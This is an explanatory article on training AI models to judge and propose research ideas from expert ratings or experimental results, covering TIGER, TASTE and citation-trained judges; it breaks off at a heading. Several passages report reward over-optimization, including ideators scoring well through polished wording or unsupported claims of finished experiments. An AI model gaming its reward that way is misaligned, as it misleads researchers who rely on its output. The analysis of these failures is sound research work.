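# Training AI research judgment on expert opinion or on experimental results

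## Research taste and the two signals it can be trained on

Research taste is the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has done the work, and to propose such ideas. Scientists have long used the phrase for a quality they recognise in good colleagues. It has become a technical subject because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write research proposals by the hundred, and can code and run some of the experiments. Computing time and researchers' attention are too limited to pursue every proposal, so someone or something has to choose.

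Developers can train an AI system to choose research ideas by having it imitate the opinions of researchers who read the ideas, or by rewarding it according to the results once someone carries them out. The two signals differ when experts share a mistaken belief or when an experiment measures the wrong thing. Much of the case for and against each method depends on how often those two situations arise.

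### Judging ideas and proposing them

Here, a judge is a model that scores or compares research ideas, and an ideator is a model that proposes them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat taste as the combination of judging ideas and proposing them. They define both abilities using $I(p)$, the total number of citations that a paper $p$ can be expected to collect over time. A judge's ability is the probability that it picks the paper with the larger $I$ from a pair in the same field and period. An ideator's ability is the average $I$ of the ideas it proposes when it starts from an existing paper.

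The judge is much easier to test than the ideator, because the papers in its test pairs already exist and their citations can be counted. A new idea has no citations or results, so grading an ideator means either asking a judge (human or machine) or carrying out the idea. A judge can also improve an ideator's output without further training, for example by scoring a hundred ideas and keeping the top one, but this only helps if at least one of them is good.

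Research groups define taste differently, and the definition determines what counts as a correct answer. Tong and colleagues use the community's long-run response as the standard, drawing on David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, aim to match the preferences of one particular researcher, so that researcher's considered rating can hardly be wrong. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, separate an idea's scores on shared criteria, such as novelty and generality, from how a person weighs those criteria against each other, so two researchers can agree on every score and still choose differently.

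Forecasters of AI progress define taste in another way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes it as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. With better taste, a project gets more value from each experiment. By this definition, a celebrated researcher could have poor taste, which is nearly impossible under the citation definition.

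### How a preference becomes a reward

Training an ideator requires scoring far more ideas than any expert would agree to read. Developers therefore collect a limited set of expert labels (ratings of ideas, or choices between two ideas), train a judge to predict them, and use the judge in place of the expert. A judge is called a reward model when its scores are used as the reward for training another model. In *TIGER*, each human researcher rates 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. The reward model trained on those ratings then stays fixed while the ideator trains, without further input from the researcher.

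Many datasets hold choices instead of ratings, since people find it easier to say which of two ideas is better than to put a number on one. The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every idea a hidden score $s$ and assumes that the probability of an expert preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

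$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A reward model is a neural network that reads the text of an idea and outputs $s$. Training adjusts the network to make the experts' choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the labelled pairs. Once trained, the network can score ideas that no expert has seen.

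The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that one scale fits all experts. If half of them prefer theory and the other half prefer engineering, a single score falls between the two groups and describes neither. Tong and colleagues don't use the formula. Their judge reasons in writing about two ideas and picks a winner, and an idea's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats in a round-robin tournament.

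Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then uses the scores to change the ideator. Gu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The ideator writes a group of ideas for the same request (eight in *TIGER*), and each idea $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives each idea an "advantage", $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. Suppose four ideas score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The algorithm adjusts the ideator's parameters to make the wording of the last idea more probable and that of the other three less probable. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move those probabilities, and the version of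 Tong and colleagues adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. If all the ideas in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the ideator learns nothing from that request.

GRPO trains a model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Gu and colleagues warn that an ideator may get high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or unsupported claims of finished experiments. This is called over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

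### Two objectives

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the ideator with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $x$ for an idea it proposes. Training on expert opinion aims at

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[P(\text{an expert prefers } x \text{ to a rival idea})\big]$$

while training on outcomes aims at

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Y(x)\big]$$

where $Y(x)$ is the experimental outcome, the measured result of carrying the idea out, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test set). A reward computed from $Y$ is an outcome reward. The same algorithm, GRPO or another, can pursue either objective. Only the source of the number changes.

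The expert objective reaches its maximum once experts always prefer the ideator's proposals. $Y$ need not have a maximum, and it can be high for an idea that every expert would have rejected. But $Y$ exists only for ideas that somebody can carry out and measure. Tong and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a known answer or a software test settles whether the output is right. Research ideas have no answer key, so Tong and colleagues turn to citations. Executing an idea provides a rough substitute for an answer key, but it takes one experiment per idea.

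Experimental results can be used to train a model that judges research ideas, as well as one that generates them. The judge compares many pairs of proposals and learns after each comparison which one performed better. It runs no experiments itself, so it can be asked about ideas that are too expensive to try.

### The available signals, from opinion to replication

The signals available to developers range roughly from pure opinion to established fact. The waiting times below are approximate and apply to machine learning research. Waits are longer in most other fields.

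| Signal | What it measures | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's rating | One person's opinion of a written proposal | Minutes |
| A panel's ratings | The opinion that several experts share | Days to weeks |
| Publication decision | Whether a few reviewers and an editor or chair found the finished paper good enough | Months after submission |
| Citations | How much later papers use, or at least mention, the work | A year or more, and still growing |
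| Measured result | What happened when someone carried out the idea, on one chosen metric | Minutes to months |
| Replication | Whether the result holds up when other people repeat the work | Months to years, and often never |

Publication decisions and citations record the research community's collective judgment. They are still opinions, though formed with more information than a reader of the proposal has. The table does not list the signals by speed. A small training run can finish in an afternoon, long before a reviewer would open the paper, which is a large part of why outcome rewards look practical in machine learning and much less so in fields like clinical medicine.

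The ratings are the only one of these signals available when someone has to choose. Fan and colleagues stress that outcomes, reviews, follow-up work and citations all come after the research has been done. A paper's acceptance or citation count therefore reflects how well its authors executed and described the idea as well as how good the idea was, and a judge trained on such labels has to separate these factors itself. Some fields also lack structured public reviews. Computer science conferences such as ICLR publish them, but in quantum research, which Fan and colleagues study, the nearest equivalent is a site where readers upvote papers.

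Even the quick signals are noisy. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, used experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals to build a benchmark of 92 pairs. The AI company Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even after the pairs were filtered for high agreement. *TastyBench*, a small test of research taste, instead ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by their citations per month over their first 15 months. Such a ranking favours efficiency improvements that other people can use directly in their own work, and it probably undervalues ideas that take years to prove useful.

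### When a panel and an experiment disagree

In a hypothetical case, five researchers read two proposals for raising a small language model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 40.0%. Proposal A is a new training objective with an attractive theoretical motivation. Proposal B is a tedious clean-up of the training data. Four of the five prefer A. Someone then runs both, and A reaches 40.5% while B reaches 43.0%.

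A Bradley-Terry judge fitted to the panel would put A ahead by $\ln(4/1) \approx 1.39$ points, which reproduces the four-to-one split. Used as a reward model in GRPO, with A and B as a group of two, it yields an advantage of +1 for A and −1 for B, and the ideator moves towards elegant objectives. With the benchmark gains as the reward (0.5 and 3.0 points), the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B. The same two proposals push the ideator in opposite directions. (In a group of two, the normalization also discards the size of the gap, so a win by a tenth of a point would have counted for just as much.)

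A single pair teaches either model very little. Over thousands of pairs, the panel-trained model learns whatever features experts tend to like, and the outcome-trained model learns whatever features tend to accompany benchmark gains. If the four researchers erred for unrelated reasons, their errors mostly cancel as labels accumulate. But if all four overrate elegant theory, more labels of the same kind only reinforce that bias in the model.

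The experiment could instead be at fault. If repeated runs of the same method differ by two or three points, B may have been lucky. The clean-up may have left near-copies of the benchmark's questions in the training data, which would raise the score. An experienced panellist might have suspected this. Or A might be the better idea at a hundred times the scale, which nobody has tested. In all of these cases, a model trained on outcomes would learn to choose B.

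### Is there room above the human range?

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that the best human researchers are nowhere near the limit of research taste. Kokotajlo used "taste" broadly to mean the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment. If the best researchers were already near that limit, the choice between the signals would matter less.

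His argument starts from the suggestion that the very best researchers may have about ten times the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile of the profession, and that the distribution shows no sign of bunching up near a limit. Yet the two have nearly the same brain size, experience and genes. If differences that small produce a tenfold gap, then a human population trillions of times larger should contain people with ten times the taste of today's best. Minds that could also differ from ours in size and structure should go further still. Since better taste means fewer experiments for the same progress, gains in taste would speed up research fairly directly. More speculatively, he added that if each doubling of taste came sooner than the one before, taste alone could drive runaway progress, which he called a "Tastularity".

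This is an argument from plausibility. Its main quantity, the factor of ten, is Kokotajlo's guess, and no one has measured it. We can observe only research output, which also depends on luck, funding, good students and an existing reputation, so taste probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the best researchers and the merely excellent ones. Seeing no limit among living researchers is also fairly weak evidence about a population trillions of times larger.

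Greenblatt largely accepted the direction of the argument and discussed how to train AIs for taste. He thought very good taste might be somewhat tricky to instil, but saw promise in training AIs to predict the results of experiments. Their predictions could then be used to decide which experiments are worth running, skipping those whose result is already close to certain. People can hardly train this way on the scale he had in mind, which was tens of thousands of experiments large and small. A researcher who saw one new result every working day would need about forty years to reach ten thousand. He said this training would give an AI system relatively clean feedback based on outcomes. In his rough model of AI progress, doubling algorithmic efficiency yields twice as much AI research labour. He thought the taste argument might raise that to about two and a half times as much, though he said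 he had no strong view of the size of the effect.

His proposal is also an argument, and it depends on whether skill at predicting small experiments carries over to larger decisions. Most experiments that can supply tens of thousands of results are small and quick. The decisions for which people value taste most, such as which direction a team should pursue for the next two years, produce few outcomes and produce them late. If the skill carries over, AIs have a source of training that no human researcher has had. Otherwise, they may become excellent at choosing the next experiment but remain ordinary at choosing the research programme.

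Kokotajlo's runaway case later became part of a quantitative forecast. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, the fastest simulated paths to superintelligence usually run through a "taste-only singularity", in which capabilities double faster and faster through better taste alone, without more computing power or better coding. Whether this happens in a given simulation depends on how quickly AIs' taste improves relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters say that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

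## Learning from individual researchers' ratings of ideas

The direct way to give an ideator one researcher's taste is to train its reward model only on that researcher's ratings. Gu and colleagues did this separately for five raters in TIGER, so their results also give evidence about how much of one person's taste carries over to another's.

### Collecting the ratings

To get ideas to compare, Gu and colleagues took 400 research requests that people had submitted to a platform called Hypogenic AI, on subjects from machine learning and the life sciences to law and the humanities. For each request, five language models of very different strength read a literature review and each proposed one idea, for a total of 2,000.

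Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas. They saw the ideas for each request together, without knowing which model had written which. Three large language models (LLMs) rated the same ideas: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each LLM scored each idea from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as novelty and feasibility, and the sum was its overall rating. LLM ratings cost little, so the team could run many more tests with them, but those tests measure the preferences of LLMs, not of researchers. Nobody is an expert in all the fields that the requests cover, so some of the researchers' ratings are probably the opinions of a well-read outsider.

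### Fitting a reward model to one rater

For each rater, the team adapted a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to read a request and an idea and output a score. Training compares all five ideas for a request at once. Let $y_j$ be the rater's score for idea $j$ and $r_j$ the model's prediction. The "listwise" loss first turns both sets of scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{y_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{y_k/T}}, \qquad \hat{p}_j = \frac{e^{r_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/T}}$$

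It then penalizes the mismatch between them:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_j p_j \log \hat{p}_j$$

The temperature $T$, here 0.5, controls how much of the probability goes to the top idea. If a researcher rates five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the target probabilities are about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Training therefore mostly rewards identifying the favourite, and the order of the other ideas matters little. With only two ideas, the predicted probability reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap divided by $T$. Unlike a record of which idea the researcher chose, the target also reflects how much better the researcher thought it was.

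The listwise loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a point to every prediction would leave it unchanged. The team therefore added a Huber loss, with a weight of 0.1, that penalizes the distance between the predicted and actual ratings. This loss grows more slowly once the error exceeds one point, so a single odd rating can't dominate. For the LLM raters, the model also had to predict the seven separate scores.

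### How well the reward models predict

The team trained the reward models on 320 requests and tested them on the other 80. The table gives the percentage of idea pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the rater, excluding pairs the rater scored equally. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Ratings to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
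|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77.4** | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | **91.9** | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | **91.7** | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | **76.6** | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | **80.0** |

For every rater, the model trained on that rater's ratings predicts them best, as Gu and colleagues hoped. The models trained on LLM ratings predict the two researchers' ratings poorly. The one trained on Haiku's ratings orders PhD 2's pairs correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly below chance. A developer who used Haiku's ratings in place of this researcher's would be training a model towards different preferences. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, since the models trained on LLM ratings also received the literature review and those trained on human ratings did not.

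The evidence for *individual* taste is more mixed. PhD 2's model predicts PhD 1's preferences almost as well as PhD 1's own model does (74.7% against 76.6%). The team also used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep, which slightly favours the matched models and could explain a two-point gap. On PhD 2's preferences, PhD 2's own model leads by more than five points, which is harder to explain this way. The ideas came from five models of unequal strength, so a reward model could get many pairs right just by learning to recognise ideas from the stronger ones. This could explain some of the accuracy that the two human-trained models share.

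### Training the ideator

The ideator is a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which a researcher could run on a single machine without sending unpublished ideas to an outside company. It trains on 324 of the requests, and the other 76 are for the final tests. Each idea that it writes passes through two more models. One rewrites the idea in neutral language, removing hype and unsupported certainty, and the reward model scores this rewritten version. The other, a quality judge, grades the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward is

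$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score and $s_d$ is the grade on quality $d$. A badly formatted response costs 2 points. Length costs nothing up to 2,000 characters, and the penalty then rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000.

An idea with a taste score of 1.5, quality grades of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a length of 3,000 characters would lose 1.25 points for quality and 1 for length, giving a reward of −0.75. An idea with the same grades but a taste score of only 0.8 and a length under 2,000 characters would get a higher reward, −0.45. The highest and lowest possible human ratings are only 4 points apart, while the quality penalties alone can subtract up to 5. The ideator is therefore learning a mixture of one person's taste and a general-purpose model's view of what makes research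 sound.

Taste scores rose during training. For example, the average score from the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings went from 3.64 to 4.77 on a scale that runs to 7. Training is designed to raise this score, so the increase doesn't show whether the rater would like the new ideas better.

In one example, given a prompt for ideas about building practice environments for AI systems that use software tools, the untrained model proposed a framework with "evolving state and multi-agent interaction". The ideator trained on Haiku's taste proposed a controlled comparison between environments that check each change of state with explicit rules and environments that leave the checking to a language model. This second proposal is narrower, and its result could favor either kind of environment. Haiku's reward model scored it 4.64, compared with 3.27 for the untrained model's proposal.

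### Did the raters like the new ideas?

In the main test, each rater chose between an idea from their own TIGER ideator and one from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. The last column below gives the probability that TIGER would win at least as often if raters chose by flipping a fair coin.

| Rater | TIGER idea preferred | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
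| PhD 1 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 10% |
| PhD 2 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 29% |
| Terra | 46 of 76 (61%) | 4% |
| Gemini | 52 of 76 (68%) | 0.1% |
| Haiku | 43 of 76 (57%) | 15% |

Both human results are consistent with no preference. Pooling them gives 36 of 60, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time. The result for PhD 1 is consistent with a true preference rate anywhere from about 45% to 78%. Performing comparably to GPT-4.1 is still respectable for a model with 8 billion parameters, but GPT-4.1 was a fairly modest baseline. It is much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that wrote the original candidate ideas.

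Gu and colleagues also had each of the three LLM raters compare ideas from the ideator trained for it with ideas from one trained for another rater. The other rater's ideator never won more than 37% of the comparisons, so the training made the ideators differ in the intended direction. The two PhD researchers did not take part in this test, so the evidence of personal taste in people comes from the reward models.

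The most informative experiments removed one part of the system at a time and had Terra compare the results with those of the full version. The ideator lost 69 of 76 comparisons when trained without the quality judge, 51 without the taste reward, and 45 without neutral rewriting. The last result could be due to chance.

The personal reward did help, but removing the impersonal quality checks did far more damage. An ideator trained on Terra's predicted taste, with only format and length checks, produced ideas that Terra rejected nine times out of ten. This looks like over-optimization, since the reward model had learned Terra's preferences among ordinary ideas, and the ideator then moved away from such ideas. TIGER also has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it relies more on the quality judge to prevent this. Choosing by taste score alone also seems to have gained very little.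 When the team had the untrained model write eight ideas and kept the one with the highest predicted taste, Terra preferred the full TIGER ideator in 60 of 76 cases, the same margin as when the untrained model wrote only one.

These results all concern ideas judged from their written descriptions. Nobody carried out any of them, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require doing the studies.

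### Why researchers disagree

TIGER treats one researcher's rating as correct by definition. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues wanted labels that other researchers would also endorse, but found these hard to get. They started from 93 real proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted them. After adding some questions of their own and discarding others, they had 45. The same model then wrote three new proposals for each question.

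Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They scored alone and stated their confidence, discussed their differences in two pairs, and then revised their scores. The two pairs never spoke to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare one researcher's preference with those of two people who had not influenced it. The table shows how often the researcher and the other pair agreed on proposals for the same question.

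| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two experienced researchers reading the same proposals agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and a restriction to strongly confident ratings. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Averaging a confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave 57%, so discussion seems to add something that averaging doesn't. But the figures for strong confidence each rest on only about 60 to 75 comparisons, and a rise from 59% to 68% could be luck.

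Anthropic's team then kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, which gave the 77% estimate of human agreement. The estimate is somewhat fragile because the cap required a fairly arbitrary choice of which pairs to drop, and random choices gave figures from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so TASTE partly measures agreement with that person. TASTE also excludes close calls by design, although a research group choosing among several decent proposals faces mostly close calls.

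Recordings of the discussions give some idea of what the researchers were disagreeing about. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the shares are approximate:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
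| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements come from misreading, missing knowledge or unclear text and instructions. Better proposals and more time could remove many of these. Experiments could, at least in principle, settle the 23% that are about facts, but not the 21% that are about how much weight to give different qualities. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple check of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. Her partner found the check unoriginal, which a positive result would not have changed, and preferred another proposal. They understood each other but kept their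 rankings.

### What the models get wrong

No model came close to the human estimate on TASTE. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, and 15 of the 19 models scored between 45% and 56%. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only Fable 5 is above chance, and only narrowly, and the order of the models means little. General ability did not help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are very strong at other tasks but scored 51% and 48%.

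Part of the problem comes from the format. The researchers and the models were both told to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how closely it answered the question. Yet when two proposals shared a question, about 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the proposals answered different questions but only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the average of five leading models by 17 points on the shared-question pairs, though there are only 18 of these.

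Models and researchers also differ in what they value. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own judgments of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their novelty scores predicted the researchers' choices much better, but were almost unrelated to the models' overall preferences. The models seem to have had useful information about novelty but given it less weight than these researchers did.

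Showing a model examples of the researchers' ratings takes fewer resources than training it on them. Adding examples to the written instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher tends to like. A reward model may well learn the same shortcuts from its training data, and they would be harder to detect because it outputs only a number.

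### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

A model can't reach 100% against labels that are partly noise. Call the choice that most of a large pool of researchers would make the consensus, and let $q$ be the probability that one researcher's choice matches it. Two independent researchers agree when both match the consensus or both miss it:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For $A = 0.77$, this gives $q \approx 0.87$. A model that always predicted the consensus would therefore score only about 87% against one researcher's labels. This is easy to confuse with the 77% level of a typical rater. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes the same distinction for another kind of subjective rating, estimating separate levels for a typical rater and an ideal, noise-free model.

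By the same reasoning, Fable 5's deficit is larger than it looks. If its errors are independent of the labels' errors, a score of 60% means it matches the consensus about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher, so the gap is 23 points rather than 17.

This simple model only approximates TASTE's own estimate, for a few reasons:

- It treats all pairs as equally hard. If researchers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling falls to 77%.
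- It treats all raters as equally reliable, while TASTE's labels come from confident researchers after discussion and the people checking them could have any level of confidence. If the labels match the consensus 95% of the time, the checkers need to match it only 80% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and the ceiling is 95%.
- Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement, which would put the simple ceiling at about 91%.

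Without TASTE's filtering, the ceiling is much lower. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written proposals from 105 computer science researchers. Where at least two researchers had judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. They agreed on feasibility, which sounds like the most objective criterion, 53.8% of the time. Small pilots in biology and physics gave similar figures. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That would normally suggest moderate agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. With hundreds of votes per AI system, the ranking of the systems was still stable and changed little when the team dropped half of the researchers. A reward model has the harder task of learning which particular idea is better,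 often from a single vote.

At 56.8% agreement, the simple model puts the ceiling, the score a perfect predictor would get, between 57% and 68%. The best LLM judge that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 72.6% against the researchers' votes. That score isn't directly comparable with the ceiling, because the two were calculated with different rules for ties and on different sets of comparisons. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sensibly treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched methods, and never of superhuman performance.

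TIGER's reward models face another limit. Each predicts one person's preferences, so its accuracy depends on how consistently that person would rate the same ideas a second time. If a researcher would repeat 90% of their own orderings, a perfect model of their stable preferences would score about 95%. The models for the two PhD researchers reached 77% and 80%. For those scores to be the best possible, the researchers would have to reverse about a third of their own preferences on a second reading. That is possible with 2,000 ideas in ten fields, but it seems more likely that the models missed part of what the researchers care about.

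## Learning from publication decisions and citations

TIGER needed 2,000 ratings from each researcher, and TASTE ended up with only 92 usable pairs. The scientific record contains far more judgments than any team could commission. Each time a journal accepts a paper or a later paper cites it, someone has judged the work worth printing or mentioning. Developers can collect data on these acceptances and citations for millions of papers at little cost.

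Publication decisions and citations fall between an opinion and an outcome, because they come from people who could see the results and sometimes used them. But they reflect what a community rewarded rather than whether the results held up. A paper that fails to replicate keeps its existing citations and may gain more from papers that refute it.

Some developers already train models on these records to help choose ideas. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one such system, SPARK, which learns from public reviews on OpenReview and then filters newly generated ideas. Tong and colleagues similarly trained a model on citations.

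### Turning citations into a judge

Tong and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. They started from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count. For example, they excluded pairs with 50 and 40 citations, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

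The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Training uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge answers each question eight times. If six answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a bad argument for the right paper gets the same reward as a good one.

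Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

### How well the judge predicts

The main test pairs are easier than the training pairs because the more-cited paper leads by at least 32 citations and has at least twice as many as the other. The scoring is stricter, though. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and has to be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for the largest Qwen3 judge, which has 30 billion parameters.

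| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

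A judge that scores 82.7% under this rule would be right between 83% and 91% of the time if it saw each pair only once. Some of the gain from training probably comes from better consistency rather than better taste. The clearest case is the smallest model, which went from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its untrained score was so far below 25% that it must have chosen mostly by position.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without any citation training. That is one point from the trained judge's score, a gap that could easily be chance on 1,000 pairs, so a general-purpose model can apparently already predict citations about as well as the trained judge. However, GPT-5.4's training data may have included information about how some of these papers were later received. The test on 2025 papers partly addresses this problem for the trained judge, because training still raised accuracy from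 69.6% to 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 model the judge was built on.

Tong and colleagues built the review-score pairs from the top and bottom tenths of submissions by average rating, after dropping papers whose reviewers were unsure or divided. The median gap was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The result shows that the judge can tell excellent submissions from very poor ones, but it is little evidence of how well the judge would do on close calls. It is also only limited evidence that the judge learned about quality and not just popularity, because the judge did nearly as well at predicting media attention, which need not track quality.

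Another possibility is that the judge recognises the topics that famous groups usually study. To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subfield. They also built 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so author fame and topic popularity can't explain everything the judge learned. The papers in a pair may still have had different co-authors or publicity, and the controls can't remove biases that affect citations within a topic.

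Some of what the judge learns is specific to a field. Training it only on computer science papers raised its accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when it was trained on all fields.

### Training the ideator by tournament

The ideator reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. It writes eight versions, and a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. With $G$ ideas in the group, the reward for idea $i$ is its win rate:

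$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats six of its seven rivals gets 0.86.

Every comparison has one winner, so the eight rewards always average 0.5, whether the ideas are all brilliant or all poor. The rewards reflect which of the ideator's ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is good. If the eight are about equally good, the tournament will still usually rank them, and the ideator then learns from noise in the judge's choices.

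To test the trained ideator, Tong and colleagues had three large language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on which of two ideas would collect more citations. The larger ideator beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers were newer than any in training. Another copy, trained against a judge with no training on citations, won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time on the same two tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing against a general-purpose model's guesses about citations, and training the judge on the 720,000 pairs added another 8 to 13 points.

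The ideator also won 61.0% of its contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. These three models were also the voters.

All of these figures are based on language models' judgments. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, no researcher graded the ideas and nobody carried any of them out. They defend the method by reporting that the three-model vote picks the more-cited paper in 84.4% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs consist of real abstracts, which often report results, whereas the ideator's abstracts describe work that nobody has done. The ideator also learned to write them for a judge that received the same instructions as the voters. If language models tend to favour a certain kind of abstract, whatever the merit of the idea, the ideator would learn to write that kind and the voters would prefer it.

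### Learning from journal tiers

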